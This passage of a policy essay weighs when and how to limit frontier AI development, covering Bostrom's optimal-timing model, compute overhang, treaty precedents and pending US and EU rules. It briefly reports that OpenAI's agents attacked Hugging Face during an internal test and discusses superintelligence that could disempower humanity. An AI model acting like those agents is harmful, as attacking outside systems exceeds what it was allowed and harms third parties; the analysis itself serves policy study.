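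The more useful version lets people wait while safety improves. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, *p* the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces *p*. Waiting slightly longer gains *rp* in the chance of surviving the launch. It loses *m₀*(1 − *p*), for people who die during the wait and would have survived a launch, less a small allowance of *m₁* for the life that people enjoy while waiting. The two sides balance when

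*p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

In Bostrom's model, people should wait to launch superintelligence until the risk that it kills everyone falls to a certain level. He sets the annual death rate at 1/40 before launch (*m₀*) and 1/1,400 after a successful launch (*m₁*). If safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the launch level is 18.6 per cent. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

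Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour a shorter wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, they should wait 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done. Placing less value on the distant future usually lengthens the wait. Expecting a much better life after launch shortens it, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor.

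Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a "safety windfall" when researchers first have the actual system to test. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best pause once the system exists at 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent, and three years for 80 per cent.

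This goes further than Amodei's case for waiting. If people could also speed up the first five years, the best course in the model, with a 20 per cent starting risk, would be to skip them and launch after a 1.3-year pause. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come so early that people think it pointless and refuse a later, more useful one.

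The advice depends on people being able to build the system and keep it contained while they test it. Someone who thinks building a superintelligence is as dangerous as using it will want the pause before it is built, as MIRI does. Even after it is built, rivals may not allow a long pause. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

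### Disputes over the cost of waiting

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate, but 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's rate is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, while real death rates are low for most people and rise with age. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but during a longer delay people now alive would grow older and their death rate would move towards Bostrom's.

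Carlsmith also calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people. If the aim is for humanity to reach a safe and flourishing future, the cost of waiting is the chance that a different catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, happens first. Carlsmith puts that at about 0.1 per cent a year. Putting both of his figures into Bostrom's formula, and keeping safety progress at 10 per cent a year, changes the answer drastically:

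| What people lose by waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Lives, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 6.0% | 11.4 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's future, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

The last row assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely. The longer waits assume that safety research keeps up its pace for decades, which neither author expects. If the risk halved every year instead, the three waits that start from a 20 per cent risk would be 2.6, 4.4 and 7.1 years. Carlsmith's own conclusion is more modest than the table. He thinks delay is worthwhile while each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and that this is easy to achieve for at least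 a few years.

Counting future generations does not mean waiting until the risk is zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs the danger of launching against humanity's other risks, finds that launching at a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble. If AI below the level of superintelligence makes engineered pandemics more likely, a long pause at that level becomes more dangerous. Carlsmith counts this as one reason to pause earlier, before such AI exists, if governments pause at all.

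In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to how Bostrom measures people's interests. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly notes that if Bostrom's model described what people want, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they are not. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

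In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but saw it as one part of a more complicated view. Read that way, the paper shows that delay harms people alive now. It gives a government much weaker grounds for choosing a date, because a threefold change in the death rate can change the optimal delay from months to years.

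### Overhang

A limit could also make later progress faster. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. One way to measure it is in factors of ten of training compute. If the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has enough chips for a 10²⁸ FLOP run, the overhang is two factors of ten. Progress after a limit is faster only if the limit ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been.

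A limit on training alone would probably increase the chip overhang, which is the computing power developers could suddenly put into training once the limit ended. Companies could still earn money by running existing models, so they would keep buying chips, though perhaps fewer. If compute kept doubling every six months, developers would have 16 times as much at the end of a two-year limit as at the start. A limit on chip production would prevent most of this growth.

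During a limit, researchers could keep finding better algorithms in small experiments and save them for later. At Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold improvement a year, two years would add a further hundredfold. That estimate comes from a period without restrictions, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments. Developers would also miss methods that work only in very large runs. A limit would therefore leave a stock of unused methods, but probably a smaller one than two normal years would have produced. Only restrictions on research would shrink that stock much further, and they are harder to check than a limit on chips.

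**Society's adaptation.** A limit gives schools, courts and security teams more time to get used to the models they already have, but no experience of the next ones. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* warns that if capabilities rose extremely fast after a limit, society might lag behind for some time, and safety researchers would have less time with the newest models. Starting the limit later would at least give people practice with models closer to the ones that come next.

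The danger in each case comes mostly from a sudden restart, so the rules for ending a limit matter as much as its starting date. Gan shows how spare chips could help. A company that starts a year late with four times the compute can follow its original schedule by using one eighth of that compute for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and serving customers. A regulator could require this split after a planned pause, but nobody could enforce it if the agreement had collapsed.

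### Three rules for starting

Governments could impose a limit now. They could instead wait for a capability trigger, naming a dangerous capability in advance and starting to legislate when evaluators detect it. Or they could pass the laws and train the inspectors now, but use the powers only if the capability appears.

Building the powers first is close to what Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions:

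1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such AI will have.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for it.

One proposal is that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. Companies would report test results and security measures, outside auditors would check them, and employees could safely report dangers. Officials would learn to evaluate models themselves. An agency could update the definition of a frontier model without a new law, and some rules could be "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

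Most of this preparation would cost companies little. A reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock think public spending on preparation would be justified even if it had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted.

They consider a treaty against frontier AI bad policy with no realistic chance in the near future. But a government that wanted a limit would need much the same information and staff, along with the legal power to stop a training run. Carlsmith supports this kind of preparation, which he calls "building the brakes". He also wants regulators to apply safety standards at each new level of capability rather than rely on one long pause to solve the problem.

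### A year-by-year comparison

This example assumes that governments choose one of these rules in January 2027. Without a limit, AI would first automate machine-learning engineering, the named capability, in January 2029. It would surpass human scientists in every field 18 months later, as in Gan's scenario. Evaluators miss the named capability for six months, and any new law takes 18 months to take effect. Once in force, a limit lasts 19 months, roughly as in Gan's main example, then collapses, and developers immediately return to full speed. The dates are invented, but the intervals between them matter.

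| | Limit now | Limit when measured | Powers now, limit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2027** | Lawmakers begin work on the limit | Development continues | Lawmakers begin work on the powers |
| **2028** | July: the limit takes effect | Development continues | July: the powers take effect, but development continues |
| **2029** | The limit holds, and the capability does not appear | January: the capability appears. July: evaluators find it and lawmakers begin work | January: the capability appears. July: evaluators find it. August: regulators stop further advances |
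| **2030** | February: the limit collapses. April: the capability appears | July: AI surpasses human scientists | The limit holds |
| **2031** | February: AI surpasses human scientists | January: the limit takes effect, six months too late | March: the limit collapses. July: AI surpasses human scientists |

Waiting for a measurement before legislating fails completely, more because legislation is slow than because discovery is late. Perfect evaluations would hardly help, because lawmakers who began in January 2029 would finish in July 2030, just as AI surpassed human scientists.

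The immediate limit does better, but the chip overhang cancels much of its effect. Compute grows about ninefold during the 19 months. After the limit ends, developers do 24 months' worth of work in 12, according to Gan's equations for research speed. A 19-month limit therefore postpones the final milestone by only seven months. It also shortens the most dangerous stretch, from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists, from 18 months to about ten.

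With the powers already in place, regulators act seven months into that stretch. Because progress is slow at first, AI has made only about 12 per cent of the gains by then, and Gan's assumptions imply that the world has faced about 4 per cent of the total danger. The limit again lasts 19 months, but this time it delays the final milestone by about a year, because less development remains for the extra chips to speed up. Researchers also spend those months studying much more advanced models.

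This result depends on choosing an early enough trigger. If governments had chosen the halfway point, which AI reaches in month 15, evaluators would have noticed it in month 21, three months after AI had surpassed human scientists. The trigger has to precede the danger by more than the likely error in testing. Regulators could also assume that a model has the capability unless its developer shows otherwise, though they would then sometimes stop a harmless model.

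When the capability arrives also matters. If it came in January 2028, the immediate limit and the prepared powers would both take effect within about seven months. If it already existed in January 2027, neither would start until AI was surpassing human scientists, so preparation can also begin too late. If the capability came only in 2033, the immediate limit would have collapsed three years earlier, while the powers would still be available unless a later government had repealed them. If a limit could last as long as necessary, starting now would be safest in every case, but it would mean waiting longer for any benefits of the more advanced AI.

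A regulator also has to use its powers, and it might hesitate when a test result is ambiguous and the industry is angry. In the example, eight months of hesitation would bring AI to the halfway point, with only three months of development left. Bostrom finds that safety tests can improve decisions about when to launch, but only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. An automatic trigger would reduce the temptation to delay but make a false alarm more harmful.

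For a global limit, both the United States and China would need such powers. An American regulator could stop American companies in August 2029, but if China had no matching law or had not agreed on the test, negotiations would begin only then. The two governments would have to settle in advance which result triggers the limit, who runs the tests, and how inspectors confirm that training has stopped. They could settle these terms without agreeing on how likely the capability is to appear, since neither would have to stop anything until it appeared.

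## What makes a limit effective

A well-timed limit can still fail if it restricts the wrong thing or nobody enforces it. The results of past treaties restricting dangerous products and weapons range from near-complete success with ozone-depleting chemicals to a huge secret violation of the ban on biological weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, at first agreeing only to halve their use of the main CFCs. They then tightened the schedule several times, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

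The circumstances were unusually favourable for limiting CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them, and DuPont alone had about a quarter of the market. Substitutes were within reach, and the big producers expected to profit from them. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that acting alone would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion.

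The negotiators also included trade penalties. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or, after a few years, products containing them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them.

Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. The violation had gone unnoticed for about six years, a long but tolerable delay because CFCs do their damage over decades and the cheats had gained only a cheaper way to make foam.

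### The weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

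The United States and the Soviet Union eventually did better with nuclear missiles. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, such as silos, because satellites could count them. Both governments then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their stocks of warheads kept growing even though they complied with the freeze.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 in front of each other's inspectors. For 13 years, each also stationed inspectors beside a missile factory in the other country, and the Americans could X-ray rail cars leaving the Soviet factory. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

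### Self-enforcement and secrecy

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, since there is no world government to enforce it. Each country must be better off joining and complying than staying out or cheating, given what the others do.

The trade penalties in the Montreal Protocol show how negotiators can arrange this. Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 units, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. A country outside the treaty loses 10 multiplied by the share of that trade it does with members, so it should join once members account for more than 40 per cent of that trade. Each country that joins raises the share for those still outside. The negotiators also delayed the start until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified, so no country had to start alone.

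A similar penalty could work on the many countries that import their AI chips. It would have less effect on China, which is trying to make its own, and almost none on the United States, home of the leading chip designers. Each would need another reason to comply, such as fear that the other would resume the race.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why rivals often fail to agree on limits even when both would save money by arming less. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the access that could have proved Iraq had no banned weapons would also have exposed the regime's security sites. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming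 over two centuries.

*Agreements Have a Clock* does not model the risk to a government's secrets, so a government worried about that risk would drop out earlier than the paper's dates imply.

A stricter AI limit makes inspections more intrusive, because inspectors checking a low compute ceiling have to account for nearly all of a site's computing time, which may mean looking at the code. Unless they can use less revealing methods, governments may have to set a looser ceiling than safety researchers want so that inspectors can check compliance.

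### Where AI differs

Few people lost anything useful when states banned biological weapons, and people who gave up CFCs could buy refrigerators that used other chemicals. A limit on AI, by contrast, has to hold even though companies, hospitals and armies know they are giving up useful capabilities. Existing models are a partial substitute, because developers could still sell access to them, but customers would lose the improvements they had come to expect.

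Civilian nuclear power is a closer parallel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. That bargain depends on a physical difference between fuel and weapons material, since a country has to enrich ordinary reactor fuel much further before it can make a bomb. With AI, the same model may be able to design both drugs and pathogens.

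The other large difference is that models can be copied. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up and know it is destroyed, but nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. Bacteria pose a similar problem, because someone can grow a large stock from one small vial, and the biological weapons treaty failed worse than the others.

The missile treaties are the better precedent for a limit that starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because inspectors can count chips as they counted missiles. Once someone has trained such a model, the biological precedent is more relevant.

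### Seven criteria

Past treaties provide good reasons for the criteria below on measurement, coverage, detection, penalties and revision. The other two criteria matter because AI is useful and most supporters of a limit want time to make it safe, whereas the ban on anthrax weapons was meant to be permanent.

1. **A measure close to the danger.** The 1972 missile agreement restricted launchers when the danger came from warheads, so both sides could comply and become more dangerous. Training compute is an imperfect measure too, so an effective rule probably also needs capability tests, with a fairly low compute threshold to identify the developers that officials should test.

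2. **Full coverage.** The limit must bind everyone able to cross the line, including armies and intelligence agencies. Exempting one capable developer gives it a head start and gives the others a reason to leave.

3. **Detection before a breach pays.** The time available depends on what a cheat stands to gain and how fast. Six years was soon enough for CFC-11, whereas the Soviet Union built an arsenal in the 15 years or so before outsiders understood what it was doing. For AI, the response window sets the deadline, and it is shorter when rivals are more equal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

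4. **Believable penalties.** A penalty deters only if somebody would really impose it. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse to buy foreign CFCs at little cost to themselves. Nobody could expect the Security Council to punish the Soviet Union over biological weapons. Harshness can even make a penalty less believable, if imposing it would badly hurt the country that did so.

5. **Room to tighten.** Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can bring forward the deadline for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new date binds every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty needs such a procedure even more, because better methods keep eroding a fixed compute ceiling.

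6. **Time used for safety.** A limit that holds for two years achieves little if researchers learn nothing in the meantime.

7. **Known exit conditions.** The last US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 because that was the date in the text, and the danger from those weapons had nothing to do with it. A fixed date for AI would also tell developers when to have their chips ready. With no way out at all, support would drain away as people thought about the benefits they were missing. A workable condition has to name the evidence required and the people who will judge it.

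*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that if a company spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety, a year of research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the company spends none, the danger falls only to 60 per cent, through what people learn anyway. If it adds to the 5 per cent the half of its compute that it previously used for capability research, the danger falls to 11 per cent. The paper does not measure these rates, but if they are right, what a company does during a pause matters about as much as whether it pauses for one year or two.

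### Two rules already in force

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can have a model taken off the market. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for those powers.

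The threshold therefore triggers duties, and a company that performs them may train as large a model as it likes. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, which is a strength. But the Act applies only to models on the European market and exempts military use. A company could train a model abroad, use it there only to speed up its own research, and never come under the Act's duties.

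American export controls restrict hardware instead. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making a version of its H100 with slower connections, the H800, that it could legally sell there. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model underlying R1. The department extended the ban to such chips a year later. Officials can tighten or loosen these rules quickly, and the Trump administration has done both.

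The other weakness is leakage. In early December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of it. Some leakage is tolerable in a policy aimed at slowing one rival, but not in a global limit.

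The Commerce Department has used export controls on a model as well as on chips. In 2026 it imposed them on Anthropic's Fable because of a vulnerability whose seriousness is disputed. LawAI, a legal research group, took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that the government had apparently been caught by surprise. Officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have been lawful for this purpose, and Anthropic got no due process. A company has less reason to fear a penalty that a court can easily overturn.

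### Four American bills

Several members of Congress have introduced bills to replace such improvisation with statutes, but none has become law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it that month. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while a second measure would temporarily pause advanced AI development.

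*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it. Developers would need a precise test to know what they may build.

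A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty" of being dissolved. The prison term would frighten an individual researcher. The threat to dissolve a company is less credible if much of the economy and the armed forces rely on it, so a smaller penalty, such as closing the offending data centre, might deter the company more.

The pause Sanders and Casar propose would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is clear but administrative. The agency could be ready in a year even if alignment research had made no progress, and the separate ban on superintelligence would remain even if researchers solved alignment. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but nobody could verify that destruction if someone had already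 made a copy.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors took seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress.

The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the total includes any later substantial modification, so a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting one large run into stages. Duties increase with a company's AI spending over the previous three years and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk.

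Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Under the revised bill, the government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have little warning of what officials might block.

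Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

Refusing a licence is a strong penalty, since the company earns nothing from a model it cannot release. But licensing at release comes too late to prevent dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

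Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft, but they have not yet introduced it. Beyer says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

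Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would pay civil penalties for violations and be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability would presumably cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

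The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a workable capability limit. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they consider the Act the strongest of the recent bills.

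They also see timing as the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. The whole advance to superhuman science in Gan's scenario takes no longer than this delay.

### How the rules compare

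The table rates each rule as if its purpose were to limit AI development worldwide. That is a harsh standard for laws that mostly have more modest aims.

| | EU AI Act | Chip export controls | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure close to the danger** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Full coverage** | No | No | No | No | No | No |
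| **Detection before a breach pays** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, at home |
| **Believable penalties** | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Room to tighten** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Time used for safety** | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Known exit conditions** | Nothing to end | No | For the pause only | Nothing to end | Partly | Partly |

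The ratings for the American bills assume that regulators would use their powers fully. The SAFE AI Act would allow but not require CAISI to set bounds on growth, and under a president opposed to limits, the agency might never set any. A law that specified a maximum rate would be harder to ignore, but if Congress chose the wrong number, it would have to pass another law to change it.

Every rule fails on coverage, which is unavoidable for a national law, but other countries could fix this by passing matching laws. China could adopt the same bounds on growth as the United States, with inspectors from each country checking the other, and the two laws together would do most of what a treaty does. The MONITOR Act would be harder to extend this way, because two governments could both license releases faithfully while their companies raced to build more capable models that they never released.

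### A strict ban in one country

Suppose the United States passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and no other country followed. The ban would immediately stop a large part of the world's frontier development, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Rivals would then catch up, which would take about a year on Gan's assumptions. After that, the ban would no longer hold back the global frontier, because countries that had not joined would be leading it.

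National limits on CFCs are a partial precedent. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. World production fell for a few years. But factories and households found other uses for CFCs, demand rose in other countries, and by the mid-1980s production was close to its earlier peak.

The spray-can ban still helped by giving American producers a reason to support international limits, which their trade group did in 1986. They expected stricter rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. A national AI ban might lead American developers to campaign for a treaty for the same reason. But they might also campaign for repeal, which would be quicker and would let them resume work. The CFC producers had substitutes to sell, so a worldwide ban offered them new business as well as fair competition.

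Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The ban would need to stay in force while diplomats negotiate, because if China expected the next Congress to repeal it, China could wait instead of making a deal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the bill's support unclear, but noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have both opposed data centres.

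A conditional ban would avoid much of this. Congress could pass a strict limit that takes effect only when China has a matching law and has admitted inspectors, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough large consumers had ratified it. The United States would not give up any of its lead by passing it, and China would know exactly what the United States was offering. But the law would do nothing if China refused. A government convinced that the next few months were the dangerous ones might still prefer to stop alone and use the year for safety research.

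### A weak rule that every major power accepts

The opposite case is a treaty that every country joins but that hardly constrains them. Barrett describes a general trade-off in which negotiators can often get many countries to accept a small sacrifice or a few to accept a large one, but can seldom get many to accept a large one.

A ceiling on training compute would fail to limit capability if methods improved enough before any developer reached it. Say every major power accepts a ceiling ten times as high as the largest training run so far. If the largest runs double in size every six months, none will reach the ceiling for about 20 months. If methods also improve tenfold a year, each FLOP will by then achieve as much as about 46 do today. A developer just below the ceiling would have the equivalent of about 460 times today's largest run, and its methods would keep improving.

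Chatham House finds most existing AI governance efforts similarly lacking in substance. They seldom go beyond transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint, and may end up "documenting this reality, instead of shaping it". A weak treaty could also reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

But the ozone agreements also began weakly. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised little more than to cooperate on research and share information about the ozone layer. Two years later they agreed to halve CFC use, then repeatedly voted for faster cuts. Scientists regularly reviewed the evidence, substitutes became cheaper, and countries outside the treaty lost trade.

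Amodei describes how stricter practices can spread among companies without a treaty. When Anthropic hires someone who was drawn by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. He says after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This may work for testing and disclosure, which burden a company fairly little. It is unlikely to persuade a company to slow down, because a rival that kept going could gain far more than a few good recruits.

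A weak rule is worth having if governments can strengthen it without negotiating a new treaty. The treaty should let a large majority vote to lower the ceiling, although the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto. Inspectors should start counting chips on the first day, even if the ceiling is still too high to constrain anyone, so that the two countries learn whether inspections work and whether they can accept them. A review every six months would suit the speed of AI progress better than the multi-year cycles common in arms control.

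Adding inspections to an existing treaty is much harder. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system to check compliance, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing trade secrets and the country's biodefence work.

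## When an effective limit would still be unwise

A treaty limiting AI capabilities could do more harm than good even if every country able to build frontier AI joined it, inspectors could tell whether each one complied, and nobody exceeded the limit.

### Opposition in principle

Adam Thierer argued as much within months of the 2023 open letter, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls control by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" (Thierer 2023). People learn what a technology can do, and how it fails, largely by trying it. If developers need permission first, they run fewer trials and everyone learns more slowly. Thierer cites historians who think American regulation slowed nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in this way.

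Thierer also thinks strict controls could create new existential risks. They might restrict liberty, make nations more hostile to each other, or deprive people of technologies that protect against other dangers. He would accept precautionary rules for a few uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Otherwise he prefers professional standards, informal norms, and constant communication between governments.

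The best reply is that trial and error works only if people survive to learn from their mistakes. They can learn from a failed drug or aircraft, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave no survivors. Thierer's argument is therefore strong for most AI but weak for any system that could cause irreversible harm.

Koonin makes the fullest recent case against a global limit. He argues that some controls would be worse than futile, and calls slowing Western developers alone "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Amodei also opposes a pause, though not every restriction. Koonin acknowledges an opposing view from his own institution, Stanford's Hoover Institution, where the historian Niall Ferguson argues in another paper that the race is dangerous enough to justify a US–China détente based on AI arms control.

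Much of Koonin's case concerns cheating, which would not matter if the limit worked. His points about lost benefits and the balance of power would still apply.

### Lost benefits

1. Safe advanced AI would prevent many deaths and make people richer.
2. A limit delays that AI.
3. Some people will therefore die, or stay poor, who otherwise would not have.
4. So a limit is unwise unless it reduces the danger from AI enough to make up for this.

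Supporters of a limit can accept all four steps, because the last one leaves open how much risk reduction is enough to justify a delay. Suppose safe AI would eventually prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that launching it now carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone. A year's delay would then lose about 28.5 million lives on average (60 million × 0.5 × 0.95, where 0.95 is the chance that launching now doesn't kill everyone). Reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of the world's 8 billion lives on average, so the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it reduces the risk by about 0.36 points, to 4.64 per cent.

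New treatments would take years to reach patients, but this hardly changes the result, because a year's delay pushes back the whole schedule. The starting risk matters much more. The table shows what share of the remaining risk one more year must remove to break even:

| Share of deaths that safe AI would prevent | Risk now 15% | Risk now 5% | Risk now 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7% |
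| 50% | 2% | 7% | 37% |
| 100% | 4% | 14% | 74% |

If the risk is 15 per cent, another year of delay is justified even when safety research is slow, but at 1 per cent it is justified only if that year's research removes much of the remaining risk. Carlsmith complains that advocates sometimes treat restraint as worthwhile even at 1 per cent or less, without asking how quickly the risk is falling.

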